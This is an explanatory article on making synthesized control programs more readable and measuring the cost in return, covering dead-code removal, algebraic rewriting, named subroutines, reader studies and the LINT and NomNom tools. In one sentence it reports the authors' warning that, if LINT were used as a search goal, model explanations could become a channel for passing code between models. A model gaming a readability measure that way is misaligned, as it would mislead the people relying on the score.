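# How to make synthesized control programs more readable, and what it costs in performance

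## What is a synthesized control program, and how would one show that it became more readable?

A control program, which research papers usually call a policy, takes the current state of a system and returns the action to take. The code inside a thermostat is a control program that an engineer wrote by hand. A computer generates a synthesized control program, either by assembling it through an automatic search or by fitting it to imitate a trained neural network. Researchers have made such programs for simulated race cars and robots, for video games, and for job scheduling.

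Much of the appeal of a synthesized control program is that a person can, in principle, read it. Crichton (2019) argues in *Human-Centric Program Synthesis* that programmers need to be able to follow what a synthesis tool produces because they re-read code, adjust it, maintain it and hand it to colleagues. But code isn't always readable. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is itself a program, written in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes. They also say that papers in the field usually support a claim of interpretability by printing a program and asserting that it is interpretable.

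### States, actions and return

In cart-pole, a standard small test problem, a cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged on top, and the program has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state is a list of four numbers: the cart's position s[0], its velocity s[1], the pole's angle s[2] and its angular velocity s[3], with positive values meaning rightward. At every time step, the program reads the state and returns one of the two pushes, and the simulator then moves the cart and pole and gives a reward. In the usual version, the reward is one point for each step the pole stays up.

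The return is the total reward that the program collects in one run. Starting positions differ from run to run, so a program has an average return and a spread around it. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define the quantity to maximize as

`R(π) = E[ Σ γ^i · R_i ]`

where π is the policy, R_i the reward at step i, γ a constant between 0 and 1, and E the average over runs. Setting γ to 1 gives back the plain total.

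### Grammars and decision trees

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language whose grammar fixes which control programs anyone, or any search, can write. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, give a toy grammar with three rules:

```
I → if(B) then C
B → b1 | b2
C → c1 | c2
```

The bar means "or". Starting from I and replacing each capital letter with one of its options yields exactly four programs, such as "if b1 then c1". Useful grammars let a rule refer to itself, which makes the number of possible programs infinite. For a racing simulator, Verma and colleagues wrote a grammar in which an expression is either a controller or an if-then-else whose two branches are again expressions. Each controller is a PID controller, a type common in engineering that computes a weighted sum of the current error, the sum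 of recent errors and the latest change. The grammar leaves the weights and the conditions blank, and the search fills them in.

A decision tree is a control program made of nested if-else tests that end in actions, called leaves. A test can compare a threshold with one state variable ("is the pole's angle at most 0.02?"), which makes it axis-aligned, or with a weighted sum of several, which makes it oblique.

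### Two routes to a program

Direct search tries programs and keeps those with a higher return. The simplest version is hill climbing, which *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) describes for Karel, a language for steering a robot around a grid. The search stores a program as a tree of its symbols, generates a fixed number of neighbouring programs, and runs them. It moves to a neighbour that earns a higher return and repeats the process, stopping when no neighbour does better. A small edit to a program can change its return a great deal or not at all, which makes it hard to search on return directly. Verma and colleagues found that doing so performed poorly in their racing task.

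Distillation avoids this by first training a neural network and then fitting a small program or tree to imitate it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. One first runs the network, records each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fits a small tree to those pairs, as one would fit any classifier. One then runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would take, adds them to the data, and fits again. The repetition matters because a slightly wrong tree drifts into states that the network never visits, so the first batch of data has no examples of them. In classic control tasks and simulated robots, Kohler and colleagues got clearly better programs from the full loop than from the first batch alone.

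Neither route takes readability into account unless someone designs it to. Nothing makes an optimizer settle on a round number when it tunes a weight to imitate a network. A tree-fitting algorithm may split a leaf because the split sorts the data slightly better, even when both new leaves end in the same action. A direct search that scores programs only by return can keep useless code that was added in the same edit as useful code.

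### A small program that is hard to read

The following cart-pole balancer has these faults in miniature. It is an invented illustration, with no measured return.

```
if 0.9731*s[2] + 0.4128*s[3] <= 0.0017:
    if s[0] <= 0.1352:
        push left
    else:
        push left
else:
    push right
```

If the pole leans right by 0.02 radians and is swinging back to the left at 0.06 radians per second, the weighted sum is 0.0195 − 0.0248, or about −0.005. That is below 0.0017, so the reader goes on to the inner test, which checks the cart's position, but both of its outcomes are "push left". Working out this one action takes two multiplications, an addition and two comparisons, the second of which is unnecessary. The program's purpose takes longer to see. Dividing the weighted sum by 0.9731 gives the angle plus 0.42 times the angular velocity, which is roughly what the pole's angle will be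 in 0.42 seconds if it keeps turning at its present speed. The program therefore pushes the cart toward the side where the pole is about to be.

Published programs have the same problems at a larger scale. The acceleration controller that Verma and colleagues print uses two of the car's 29 sensors and consists of one test and two long formulas, each with the weights 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79. The formulas differ only in the target for engine speed, 0.44 in one and 0.40 in the other, but a reader has to compare them symbol by symbol to see this. The test checks that 0.001 minus the track position and 0.001 plus the track position are both positive, which means that the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. The program could be summarized as "aim for 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere", but readers have to work that out themselves. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) prints a rule that compares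 a weighted sum with zero, using six constants and five abbreviated features, to decide whether to favour the job with the most work remaining. The paper describes such programs as human-readable and leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

Each kind of difficulty has a design choice that addresses it.

| Difficulty for the reader | Where it shows | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Code that never affects an action | The test on s[0] | Exact simplification |
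| Quantities without names | s[2], s[3] and their weighted sum | Named intermediates |
| Arbitrary constants | 0.9731, 0.4128, 0.0017 | Rounding |
| Parts that matter only rarely | Branches that few states reach | Lossy pruning |
| Length and depth | Trees with more leaves than a reader can keep track of | Size limits or a complexity penalty during the search |
| Operations that are hard to do in one's head | Sums that mix angles and velocities | A different language, for example one with axis-aligned tests only |

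Exact simplification rewrites the program without changing any of its actions. A named intermediate is a variable or subroutine that names a quantity or condition, and adding one can also leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Lossy pruning removes parts of a finished program even though some actions will change, and a complexity penalty lowers a program's score for each unit of size or depth. Lossy pruning, complexity penalties, rounding and a change of language can all reduce return.

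### What "more readable" could mean

Software engineers have studied the readability of ordinary code for decades without agreeing on a definition. Many papers repeat Buse and Weimer's definition, "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand", which makes readability a matter of opinion. In *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) distinguish readability from comprehensibility, because a person can read familiar keywords in a tidy layout and still not understand the code. They add that most experiments define what they measure only implicitly, by how they measure it.

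The most useful test of a control program's readability seems to be what a reader can do with the text. Kohler and colleagues, following the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, distinguish between reproducing a single decision by hand and reading through the whole program. A deep decision tree with hundreds of leaves is easy to follow for any one state, because the reader traces only one path, but almost nobody could say what the tree does overall. Anyone who claims that a program became more readable should therefore say which of the two became easier.

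### Ranking the evidence

Readers' performance on tasks deserves the most weight because it shows what people were able to do with the program. Ratings come next, followed by readability proxies, which are quantities such as leaf count that a computer can calculate without readers. Each kind of evidence is incomplete, and the tasks also differ from one another.

Readability tests for control programs most often ask people to predict the program's action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and selected game states, and asked which action the tree would take. They recorded accuracy, response time and a trust rating. A careful reader could answer every question correctly without learning anything about how the tree plays. In one of the paper's worked examples, feature 13 is 6.81, above 0.81, so the reader goes right; feature 7 is 0.00,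 below 1.97, so the reader goes left; and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left again and arrives at action 7. The features are outputs of a neural network and have no stated meaning. The study also used only one tree, so it can't show that one version of a program is easier to read than another.

People can also answer correctly by chance. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) tested a driving policy by having people choose between two steering angles or answer "I don't know", so someone who guessed an angle would be right half the time. The paper describes the test as minimal.

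Asking people to explain a routine in their own words comes closer to measuring understanding, but someone has to mark the answers. Asking them to choose the matching behaviour, usually from short videos, avoids this but makes guessing possible again. Bashir and colleagues, who used such questions, note that implausible wrong options let people answer correctly without fully understanding the program.

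Ratings are easy to collect, and people can be asked about readability directly, but how well they feel they understand something can differ from how well they do. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports such a gap, though for summaries of policies rather than programs. Its 20 participants answered more questions correctly with the new kind of summary, yet their ratings showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the older one looked like a familiar flowchart. A rating of trust, like the one in *ReShap*, is even weaker evidence of readability, since someone may trust a controller because it plays well.

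Readability proxies don't involve human readers. They are exact and repeatable, and they can score thousands of programs, which is why Kohler and colleagues use a program's run time and its size in bytes. For ordinary code, though, *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reports only small correlations between code metrics and human measures of comprehension, and *Back to the Future* (2026) calls structural complexity metrics indirect proxies for the readability that people perceive. The cart-pole program shows one reason. Deleting the useless test reduces the leaf count from three to two, but writing "pole angle" for s[2], or 1 for 0.9731, doesn't change the count, however much it helps the reader. Half of the design choices in the table have no effect on the leaf count.

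Two reviews show how researchers have measured readability. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code. Of these studies, 83.3% measured whether readers answered correctly, 55.6% collected readers' opinions and half measured time. Nine relied on opinion alone, which Oliveira and colleagues call a clear threat to validity. Wyrich and colleagues found a similar mix in 95 comprehension experiments from 1979 to 2019. In 33, people answered questions about the code, in 26 they worked out a program's output and in 22 they wrote a summary.

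### Do the measures agree?

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*. They use "proxy" for any measurement that stands in for comprehension, including tasks and ratings done by people. They took eight Java methods of 18 to 22 lines from open-source projects and had five professional engineers rank them from easiest to hardest. The engineers described what each method did, ranked the methods, and then revised their rankings over two further rounds in which they saw each other's reasons. Of the 28 possible pairs of methods, the engineers contradicted each other on 13 after the first round and on 4 after the last.

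Then 44 computer science students read the same methods, answered questions about them and rated their difficulty. This produced 14 measures, each with its own ranking of the methods. Arvan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare these rankings with the engineers'. τ is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. If there are no ties, it equals the number of pairs of methods in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

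| What the students' data recorded | Agreement with the engineers (τ) |
|---|---|
| Time to work out the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| The same, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary of the function | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the code's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
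| Correctness on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

Working out an output is very close to predicting a control program's action, so the top result is encouraging for that task, provided that the experimenter times the readers. Time was consistently a better measure than correctness, which makes sense for small programs, because most careful readers eventually get the answer and differ in how hard they had to work. Questions about syntax, such as whether a variable occurs in a condition, look useless as a measure of understanding.

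The evidence against ratings is weaker than it first looks. The best task put 26 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order as the engineers did (τ = 0.86), and the better rating put 23 (τ = 0.64). Only the top five measures reached statistical significance. Arvan and colleagues call the ratings weak in their introduction and moderate in their results, and "moderate" fits the numbers better. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the engineers' order is itself a judgment of difficulty, though a careful one by experts. None of the eight methods is a control program. The closest is probably atan2, a chain of nested tests on the signs of two numbers, which the engineers ranked among the hardest.

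The students got faster as the session went on, with no loss of accuracy. If a study always showed the original program first and the simplified one second, this practice effect would make the simplified program seem more readable than it is. Anyone who had understood the original would also already know what the simplified version does. It is safer to randomly assign each reader one version and compare times and errors between the groups.

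### Reporting the cost in performance

The comparison has to cover performance as well as readability. An exact simplification keeps the program's action the same in every state, so the return stays the same and doesn't need to be measured. Any other change requires measuring the return before and after, over enough runs to show how much it varies.

How often the new program picks the same action as the old one is not a reliable measure of how well it performs. In a lunar-landing task, Qian and colleagues distilled one network into a decision tree and into a logistic regression, a formula that scores each action by a weighted sum. The tree agreed with the network in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned 45.6% of the network's return and the logistic regression 198.4%. A few departures from the network's choices can crash the lander if they come at the wrong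 moment, while many others do no harm or even help. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a diagnostic.

Percentages of the original return can also mislead. A score of 198.4% is mostly a sign that the original network was poor. Returns can also be negative, and a third surrogate for the same network scored −1471.0%, which is hard to interpret beyond showing that the surrogate did very badly. Some of the networks in the study took a single action throughout, so every copy matched them perfectly and the comparison was uninformative. A report should therefore give the raw returns alongside any percentage. Kohler and colleagues use a more reliable scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and the original network scores 1.

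To show the spread, they average each program's return over 100 runs, summarize many programs by the interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half), and compute a 95% interval by resampling the results. The interquartile mean keeps a few extreme results from dominating a comparison between methods. It is a poor choice for the runs of a single controller because it leaves out the worst quarter, which is where the pole falls over. What to repeat also depends on the change. If someone rounds the constants in a finished program, running both versions many times is enough, preferably from the same starting states. If the change acts during the search, as a complexity penalty does, the whole search needs repeating because each search may produce a different program.

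Last, one should set a tolerance for lost performance before seeing the results, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to accept the preferred program. For cart-pole, where a run in the usual version ends after 500 steps, one might decide to accept a simplified program if it loses at most 10 steps on average. It should then be accepted only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below 10. Finding "no significant difference" is a much weaker result, since a handful of noisy runs will produce it for almost any pair of programs.

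## What is gained by removing code that does nothing?

Exact simplification doesn't reduce performance, because it leaves every action as it was. Anyone who uses it still has to establish that the rewrite is exact and that people read the program better afterwards.

### How the rewrites work

The simplest rewrite merges branches that end in the same action. A simplifier starts at the leaves and works upwards. Wherever both outcomes of a test are identical, it deletes the test and keeps the outcome. In the cart-pole balancer, the test on s[0] leads to "push left" either way, so the program shrinks to:

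```
if 0.9731*s[2] + 0.4128*s[3] <= 0.0017:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

A reader can now predict any action with one comparison. The reader can also see more easily that the program ignores the cart's position, so nothing in it keeps the cart from drifting off the end of the rail. Merging works from the bottom of the tree upwards because one merge can make the two outcomes of the test above it identical as well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, a tool that distills a neural network into a decision tree, includes a merging step, and prints the tree as Python code.

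Other tests can only come out one way. If the program has already established that the pole's angle is at most 0.02, a later test of whether it is at most 0.05 always succeeds, so its "no" branch is unreachable. For axis-aligned tests, a simplifier can find such cases by tracking an interval for each variable down the tree, narrowing it at every test and deleting any later test that the interval already settles. For oblique tests, it can use a linear-programming solver to check whether any state satisfies all the conditions on the path and still takes the supposedly unreachable branch.

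Programs with assignments, loops or orders can also contain statements that have no effect. For example, a program may assign a value to a variable and then overwrite it before anything reads it. MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game, skips any order that a unit can't carry out, so telling a worker to train soldiers does nothing.

Searches do leave behind code that does nothing. Bashir and colleagues print five programs that a hill-climbing search found for the grid robot Karel, and at least two of them contain code that could be removed. The program for a task called FourCorners sits entirely inside "if the left is clear" and begins with a loop that runs "while the left is clear". The loop already does nothing when the left is blocked, so the "if" is redundant. In the Seeder program, the robot walks until it reaches a cell without a marker and then tries to pick up a marker that is never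 there, and it does this five times.

TopOff looks like a more extreme case. The robot has to add a marker to every marked cell in the bottom row of an otherwise empty grid, 12 cells wide. The printed program has 14 lines, of which these five seem to do all the work:

```
move
repeat 10 times:
    if a marker is here:
        put a marker
    move
```

The other nine lines form two loops. One runs while the cell to the robot's right is clear, and the other runs while the cell to its left is blocked. If the robot starts in the bottom-left corner facing along the row, it always has the wall on its right and open grid on its left, so neither loop ever runs.

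### Algebraic rewriting and equality saturation

Algebraic rewriting replaces a formula with an equivalent one. In Verma and colleagues' racing controller, it can shorten the two-part test for the centre line to |track position| < 0.001. It can then merge the two near-identical formulas into one, because "if c then f(a) else f(b)" equals "f(if c then a else b)". In the merged formula, the test determines only the target engine speed.

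The order of the rewrites can matter. Take a formula that a search might produce, counting its variables, constants and operators as symbols:

| Step | Formula | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4*(s[2] + s[3]) − 0.4*s[2] | 9 |
| Multiply out | 0.4*s[2] + 0.4*s[3] − 0.4*s[2] | 11 |
| Cancel | 0.4*s[3] | 3 |

A simplifier that accepts only shorter formulas stops at the first row, but one that also accepts longer formulas may take steps that lead away from a simpler formula.

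Equality saturation avoids the problem by keeping every form it finds. It stores them in a graph made of groups, each holding all the forms of one expression that the rules have so far shown to be equal. Forms share their common parts, so a modest graph can represent a huge number of formulas. In each round, the tool applies every rule wherever it matches and adds the results to the groups. When a round adds nothing new, the graph is saturated, and the tool extracts the form with the lowest score. The score can be the number of symbols, or it can give more weight to operations that are hard to do in one's head.

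Some sets of rules generate new forms forever, so the tool often stops at a time or memory limit. Even if it runs until the rules produce nothing new, it finds only the simplest form those rules can reach, and "simplest" depends on the measure used to rank forms, which is itself a proxy for readability.

### Proof and sampling

Suppose two programs return the same action in every state and start from the same state. They take the same first action, so the next state and the reward have the same probabilities under both. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so each possible run has the same probability under both programs. Their average return and its spread are therefore identical.

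The cut to TopOff is justified because both versions take the same actions in every state the task can produce. The shorter program is therefore a safe replacement only on that task. On a grid with walls in the middle, the two versions could behave differently.

It is usually quick to prove that two decision trees are equivalent. A checker pairs each leaf of the old tree with every leaf of the new tree that ends in a different action, and tests whether any state could reach both. If no state can for any pair, the trees are equivalent. No method can decide equivalence for all programs with loops, but small tasks can be checked exhaustively. If each of TopOff's 12 bottom cells starts with one marker or none, there are 2^12 = 4,096 starting grids, and someone could run both versions on all of them. That would also show whether some quirk of the simulator makes the nine lines matter.

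Checking a sample of states gives weaker evidence that the programs always choose the same action. If they agree on 10,000 independently drawn states, they could still differ in up to about 0.03% of states (the 95% upper limit, found by solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 for p). If the states came from cart-pole runs of 500 steps, that limit would mean a different action about once every seven runs. Random samples are also likely to miss rare emergencies, where a single action may decide whether the pole falls.

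Rounding can make two tests give different results even when algebra proves them equivalent. For example, "0.1 + x ≤ 0.3" and "x ≤ 0.2" are algebraically the same test, but in standard floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so at x = 0.2 the first test fails and the second succeeds. Such cases are rare and lie at a threshold, but a rewrite that ignores them is exact only up to rounding error. Merging identical leaves doesn't have this problem because it involves no arithmetic.

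### Rewriting by language models

Language models can restructure a program in ways that nobody has written a rule for, but the result can be hard to check by eye, as an example from Bashir and colleagues shows. In the original program, a robot searching a maze turns right if that way is clear. Otherwise it keeps turning left until the way ahead is clear, and then it moves. GPT-4, given a verbal description of this program, wrote a version in which the robot turns left once and then starts again by checking its right. The two programs are equivalent, but seeing this takes a small geometric argument: after a left turn, the cell on the robot's right is the one that was just blocking its way, so the robot never turns back and undoes the left turn.

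*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) warns that restructured code can pass a project's existing tests and still behave differently from the original. It recommends differential fuzzing, in which a tool runs the old and new code on many generated inputs and reports any difference in output. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the fuzzing study evaluated only the 3,538 of 4,368 generated rewrites that remained after filtering, so its error rates don't describe everything the models produced.

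Fuzzing suits control programs because their input is often a short list of numbers. A fuzzer should try states on both sides of every threshold as well as states from real runs. Even then, it can find differences between the original program and the rewrite but can't rule them out. Where a proof is feasible, it is safest to let the language model propose rewrites and accept only those that a checker proves equivalent. A bad proposal then wastes only some computing time.

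### What readers made of added clutter

Bashir and colleagues tested readers of synthesized programs in two studies. In the MicroRTS study, 60 people read two 11-line programs and a version of each lengthened to 23 lines with code that never affected play. The participants were closer to beginners than experts, rating their programming experience 1.78 on average on a four-point scale. After a tutorial on the game and its language, they saw the programs in random order, rated how interpretable each one was from 1 to 5, and then tried to pick the video that matched its behaviour. In the Karel study, 33 somewhat more experienced people did the same for the five Karel programs, without cluttered versions.

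| Program | Lines | Average rating | Correct video | LINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS, first program | 11 | 3.90 | 56% | 0.75 |
| The same with clutter | 23 | 3.40 | 49% | 0.71 |
| MicroRTS, second program | 11 | 3.90 | 59% | 0.84 |
| The same with clutter | 23 | 3.19 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Karel, StairClimber | 5 | 4.25 | 75% | 0.93 |
| Karel, Maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% | 0.63 |
| Karel, FourCorners | 12 | 2.94 | 56% | 0.01 |
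| Karel, Seeder | 12 | 2.53 | 66% | 0.02 |
| Karel, TopOff | 14 | 3.09 | 31% | 0.05 |

Clutter lowered the ratings of both MicroRTS programs by a statistically significant amount. The share of correct video choices also fell, by 6 and 19 percentage points, but these drops were not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that clutter had no effect, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points. The ratings are also imperfect evidence because the same people saw both versions, and some may have rated the cluttered one lower simply because it was longer.

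The Karel programs all use the same language, yet their ratings run from 2.53 to 4.25, so the language alone doesn't make a program readable. Seeder had the lowest rating, but participants chose the correct video fairly often, perhaps because the wrong videos were easy to rule out, as some reported. TopOff had the fewest correct choices, but the programs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether its two idle loops were the cause.

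### LINT and line counts

The last column of the table is the LINT score, which Bashir and colleagues designed as an inexpensive substitute for tests with people. One language model receives the program and a description of its language, and explains in plain words what the program does, without programming jargon or line-by-line instructions. A second model checks the explanation against these rules, and if the explanation fails, the first model writes a new one. A third model then writes a program using only the explanation and the same description of the language. The score in the table is the share of states in which the rebuilt program takes the same action as the original, averaged over repeated attempts. An alternative version compares returns. The idea is that a readable program's behaviour can be put into words, whereas a neural network could be rebuilt this way only if the explanation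 listed its weights.

With GPT-4 in all three roles, the score fell as the amount of useless code increased. The average across 20 MicroRTS programs dropped from 0.72 to 0.65 with a little useless code and to 0.58 with more. For the five Karel programs, it dropped from 0.33 to 0.18 and then to 0.09. The score agreed less well with human readers. Its correlation with their ratings was 0.28 in MicroRTS and 0.45 in Karel, and with correct video choices it was 0.13 and 0.20.

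This was still better than asking GPT-4 to score the programs directly. Those scores had almost no correlation with the ratings in Karel and a slightly negative correlation in MicroRTS, where GPT-4 scored both cluttered programs above the originals.

LINT is best suited to detecting large differences. The drop in score for the first MicroRTS program, from 0.75 to 0.71, is within the margin of error. The score also depends on the model, and a stronger model than GPT-4 would probably rebuild some programs that GPT-4 could not. Scores from different versions of the method aren't comparable, because in their earlier paper Bashir and colleagues used the best of five attempts instead of the average. They also warn against using LINT as the goal of a search, since the explanations could become a way to pass code from one model to another.

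Bashir and colleagues conclude that line counts and similar measures don't reliably track readability. Their user studies support this only in part. Within each game, longer programs mostly received lower ratings, with TopOff as the main exception. The relation reverses only in a set of C programs, which compares three ordinary programs of 11 to 18 lines with three of 4 to 9 lines from a contest for unreadable code. Bashir and colleagues scored these themselves, without reader ratings, giving each ordinary program a 1 and each contest entry a 0. Those scores are a reasonable assumption, and the contest entries show that squeezing code into fewer lines can make it unreadable. But when the lines removed are dead code, a lower line count seems a fair sign that the program has become more readable.

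### Does removing clutter help as much as adding it hurts?

The MicroRTS study added clutter to programs instead of removing it, but deleting the added lines restores the originals, so the comparison still estimates what a new reader would gain from removing those lines. A bigger problem is that the lines are atypical, because Bashir and colleagues wrote them to obscure the programs and doubled their length. The useless code a search leaves behind may be a single test or most of the program, and the benefit of removing it presumably varies just as much.

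Romano, Vendome and colleagues, in *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, directly measured the effect of removing dead code, though in ordinary Java applications. They deleted methods and classes that the applications never used. When a method hadn't run in their trials, they inspected it by hand before deleting it. They randomly gave 77 students either the original or the cleaned code and asked each five open questions about it. Students with the cleaned code answered 61% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 41% for the others. The difference appeared in all three of their comprehension experiments, and the time taken did not differ significantly.

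This is the best evidence that removal helps, but the gain is probably smaller for control programs. Romano and colleagues chose questions that involved the dead code, where it would do the most harm. Their applications also ran from about 1,300 to 42,000 lines, so readers had to find the code that mattered. Many control programs fit on a page. The advantage disappeared when 47 of the students went on to modify the application they had just studied. They got 54% of the changes right with the cleaned code and 53% with the original.

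The effect on accuracy is harder to detect in snippets closer to the size of a control program. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, asked students what short pieces of code would print. When the code contained a dead or repeated statement, such as an assignment that the next line overwrites, 2 of 27 answers were wrong, compared with 0 of 29 without it, a difference that is far from significant. When shown both versions side by side, 23 of 43 students found the one with the useless statement more confusing, and none found the clean one more confusing. As in MicroRTS, the effect on opinions was clearer than the effect on accuracy.

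Useless code probably does the most harm when it looks as if it matters. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine had 162 programmers predict the output of short Python programs. One program passed a variable to functions named "add_1" and "twice", which returned nothing and left the variable at 4. About half of the participants got the output wrong, and many answered 22, which would have been correct if the functions had done what their names implied. Both versions of the program contained the useless calls, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing them would have helped. The cart-pole test on s[0] could mislead readers in the same way, by suggesting that the cart's position affects the action.

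No one appears to have removed dead code from a synthesized control program and then tested readers on the result. Kohler and colleagues had 19 machine-learning practitioners compare INTERPRETER's programs with those of other methods, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the merging step. TopOff would be a good place to start. An experimenter could give half of the readers the 14-line version and half the five-line version, and time how long they take to work out where the robot puts its markers.

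## Do named intermediate variables help readers?

After the useless test is removed, the cart-pole balancer still compares 0.9731*s[2] + 0.4128*s[3] with 0.0017, and the code doesn't show what s[2], s[3] or their weighted sum stands for. Adding names can make this clear, but it can mean giving an existing variable a meaningful name, pulling an expression out under a new name, or building a library of named subroutines. These three changes affect readers differently, and experiments often test two of them at once.

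### Renaming, extraction and libraries

Renaming swaps one label for another and leaves the structure of the program alone:

```
if 0.9731*pole_angle + 0.4128*turning_speed <= 0.0017:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

If each number in the list has a name, a reader doesn't have to remember which is which. There is little risk of error, because the task description already supplies the names. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which professional C# developers found a defect in short pieces of code faster when the variable names were whole words rather than abbreviations or single letters. The label s[2] is about as informative as a single letter, so renaming it should help in the same way.

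Extraction gives a name to something that had none:

```
angle_soon = 0.9731*pole_angle + 0.4128*turning_speed
if angle_soon <= 0.0017:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The test is now easy to read aloud. But someone had to interpret the sum before naming it, and the name is still slightly inaccurate, because the sum is about 97% of the pole's projected angle. The program is also a line longer. Naming an expression shortens a program only when the expression occurs more than once, as the long formula in Verma and colleagues' racing controller does.

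A learned library applies extraction across many programs. A tool collects programs that solve a range of tasks, looks for fragments that recur, and turns each one into a subroutine that later programs can call. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, choose the fragments by minimizing a total length:

`size of the subroutine + size of all the programs after rewriting`

Suppose a fragment of m symbols occurs k times and each call to the new subroutine takes one symbol. The total then changes from km to m + k symbols, which is smaller only if (k − 1)(m − 1) is greater than 1. A three-symbol fragment qualifies if it occurs twice, but a fragment that occurs once never qualifies, however hard it is to understand. The weighted sum in the cart-pole program has seven symbols and occurs once, so a tool that follows this rule would leave it unnamed, although it is the part of the program that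 most needs a name.

### When names can change the return

Renaming and extraction are normally exact simplifications, because replacing an expression with a name for its value leaves every action unchanged. This can fail when a program acts while it runs. For example, if a Karel program stores whether the way ahead is clear in a variable and the robot then moves, the stored value may be out of date. A named subroutine avoids this by checking again at every call.

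Limiting the learner to named concepts can reduce return. Suppose a designer wants a cart-pole program that anyone can follow, and allows just two conditions, "the pole leans right" and "the pole is turning right". These distinguish four situations with two possible pushes in each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible behaviours. The original balancer isn't one of them. When the pole is turning left at 0.06 radians per second, the balancer pushes left if the pole leans right by 0.02 radians, but pushes right if it leans right by 0.05 radians, because the weighted sum is then about 0.024. Both states count as "leaning right, turning left", so the restricted program has to push the same way in both.

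The best program in the restricted language can't outperform the best one in the full language, because the full language contains every restricted program. The performance loss depends on how much the distinctions that the restricted language can't express matter for the task, so a designer has to measure it in each case. Adding a third condition, "angle_soon is above 0.0017", would remove the loss here, but only because that condition already states the rule the synthesizer was supposed to find.

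Adding named subroutines while keeping all the basic operations is safer. It removes no programs, so it can't lower the best return available. It can still change which program a search finds. In Grand and colleagues' experiments on editing strings, reasoning about scenes of objects, and drawing figures, it raised the share of test tasks solved in some cases and lowered it in others. That share isn't the same as return, since a program either solves a task or doesn't.

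Given a fixed amount of time and only the basic operations, a conventional search solved 22% of the string tasks, 29% of the scene tasks and 1% of the drawing tasks. With LILO's final learned library, it solved 64%, 93% and 41% in the same time. This search ignores subroutine names, so the gain came from having the subroutines available.

A language model does use the names. In string editing, a model writing programs without a library solved 76% of the tasks on average. With a library of subroutines that had labels such as "fn_42", it solved 53%. After another model named and documented the subroutines, the first model solved 63%, recovering less than half of the loss. In the scene tasks the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and in drawing the names made no difference.

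LILO's documentation step gives a language model each subroutine and solved tasks that use it, and the model writes a name and a description. The model names subroutines in order, so later names can build on earlier ones. For example, after naming a pattern for vowels "vowel_regex", it could describe another routine as replacing consonants. Mistakes can spread in the same way. In the drawing library, the model gave two routines that draw polygons names about looping, moving and rotating, and it described a length in one of them as doubling when it is constant. A person who trusted that description would misunderstand every program that calls the routine.

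### NomNom: testing a name by rebuilding the routine

In *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024) built NomNom, a tool that checks names before showing them. They applied it to list-processing programs from DreamCoder, an earlier library-learning synthesizer. One of these programs sorts a list of numbers using a subroutine, g2, that returns the largest number in a list. It finds that number indirectly, by keeping every element that has no greater element in the list and then taking the first one kept.

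Given only the code for g2, GPT-3.5 named it "getFirstItemMinThanArgumentValue". When Nazari and colleagues replaced the bodies of g2 and another routine with equivalent ordinary Python, the model named both correctly, so the strangeness of the synthesized code was at least part of the problem. NomNom gets around this by adding evidence about what the code does.

It first runs the whole program on the examples that the user originally supplied, and records what goes into and comes out of each subroutine. Sorting [9, 2, 7, 1] calls g2 four times:

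| Input to g2 | Output |
|---|---|
| [1] | 1 |
| [2, 1] | 2 |
| [2, 7, 1] | 7 |
| [9, 2, 7, 1] | 9 |

Some of DreamCoder's subroutines return another function instead of a number or a list. For these, NomNom records the whole chain of inputs and the ordinary value it finally produces. It then gives a language model the subroutine's code and the recorded examples, and asks it to name the subroutine.

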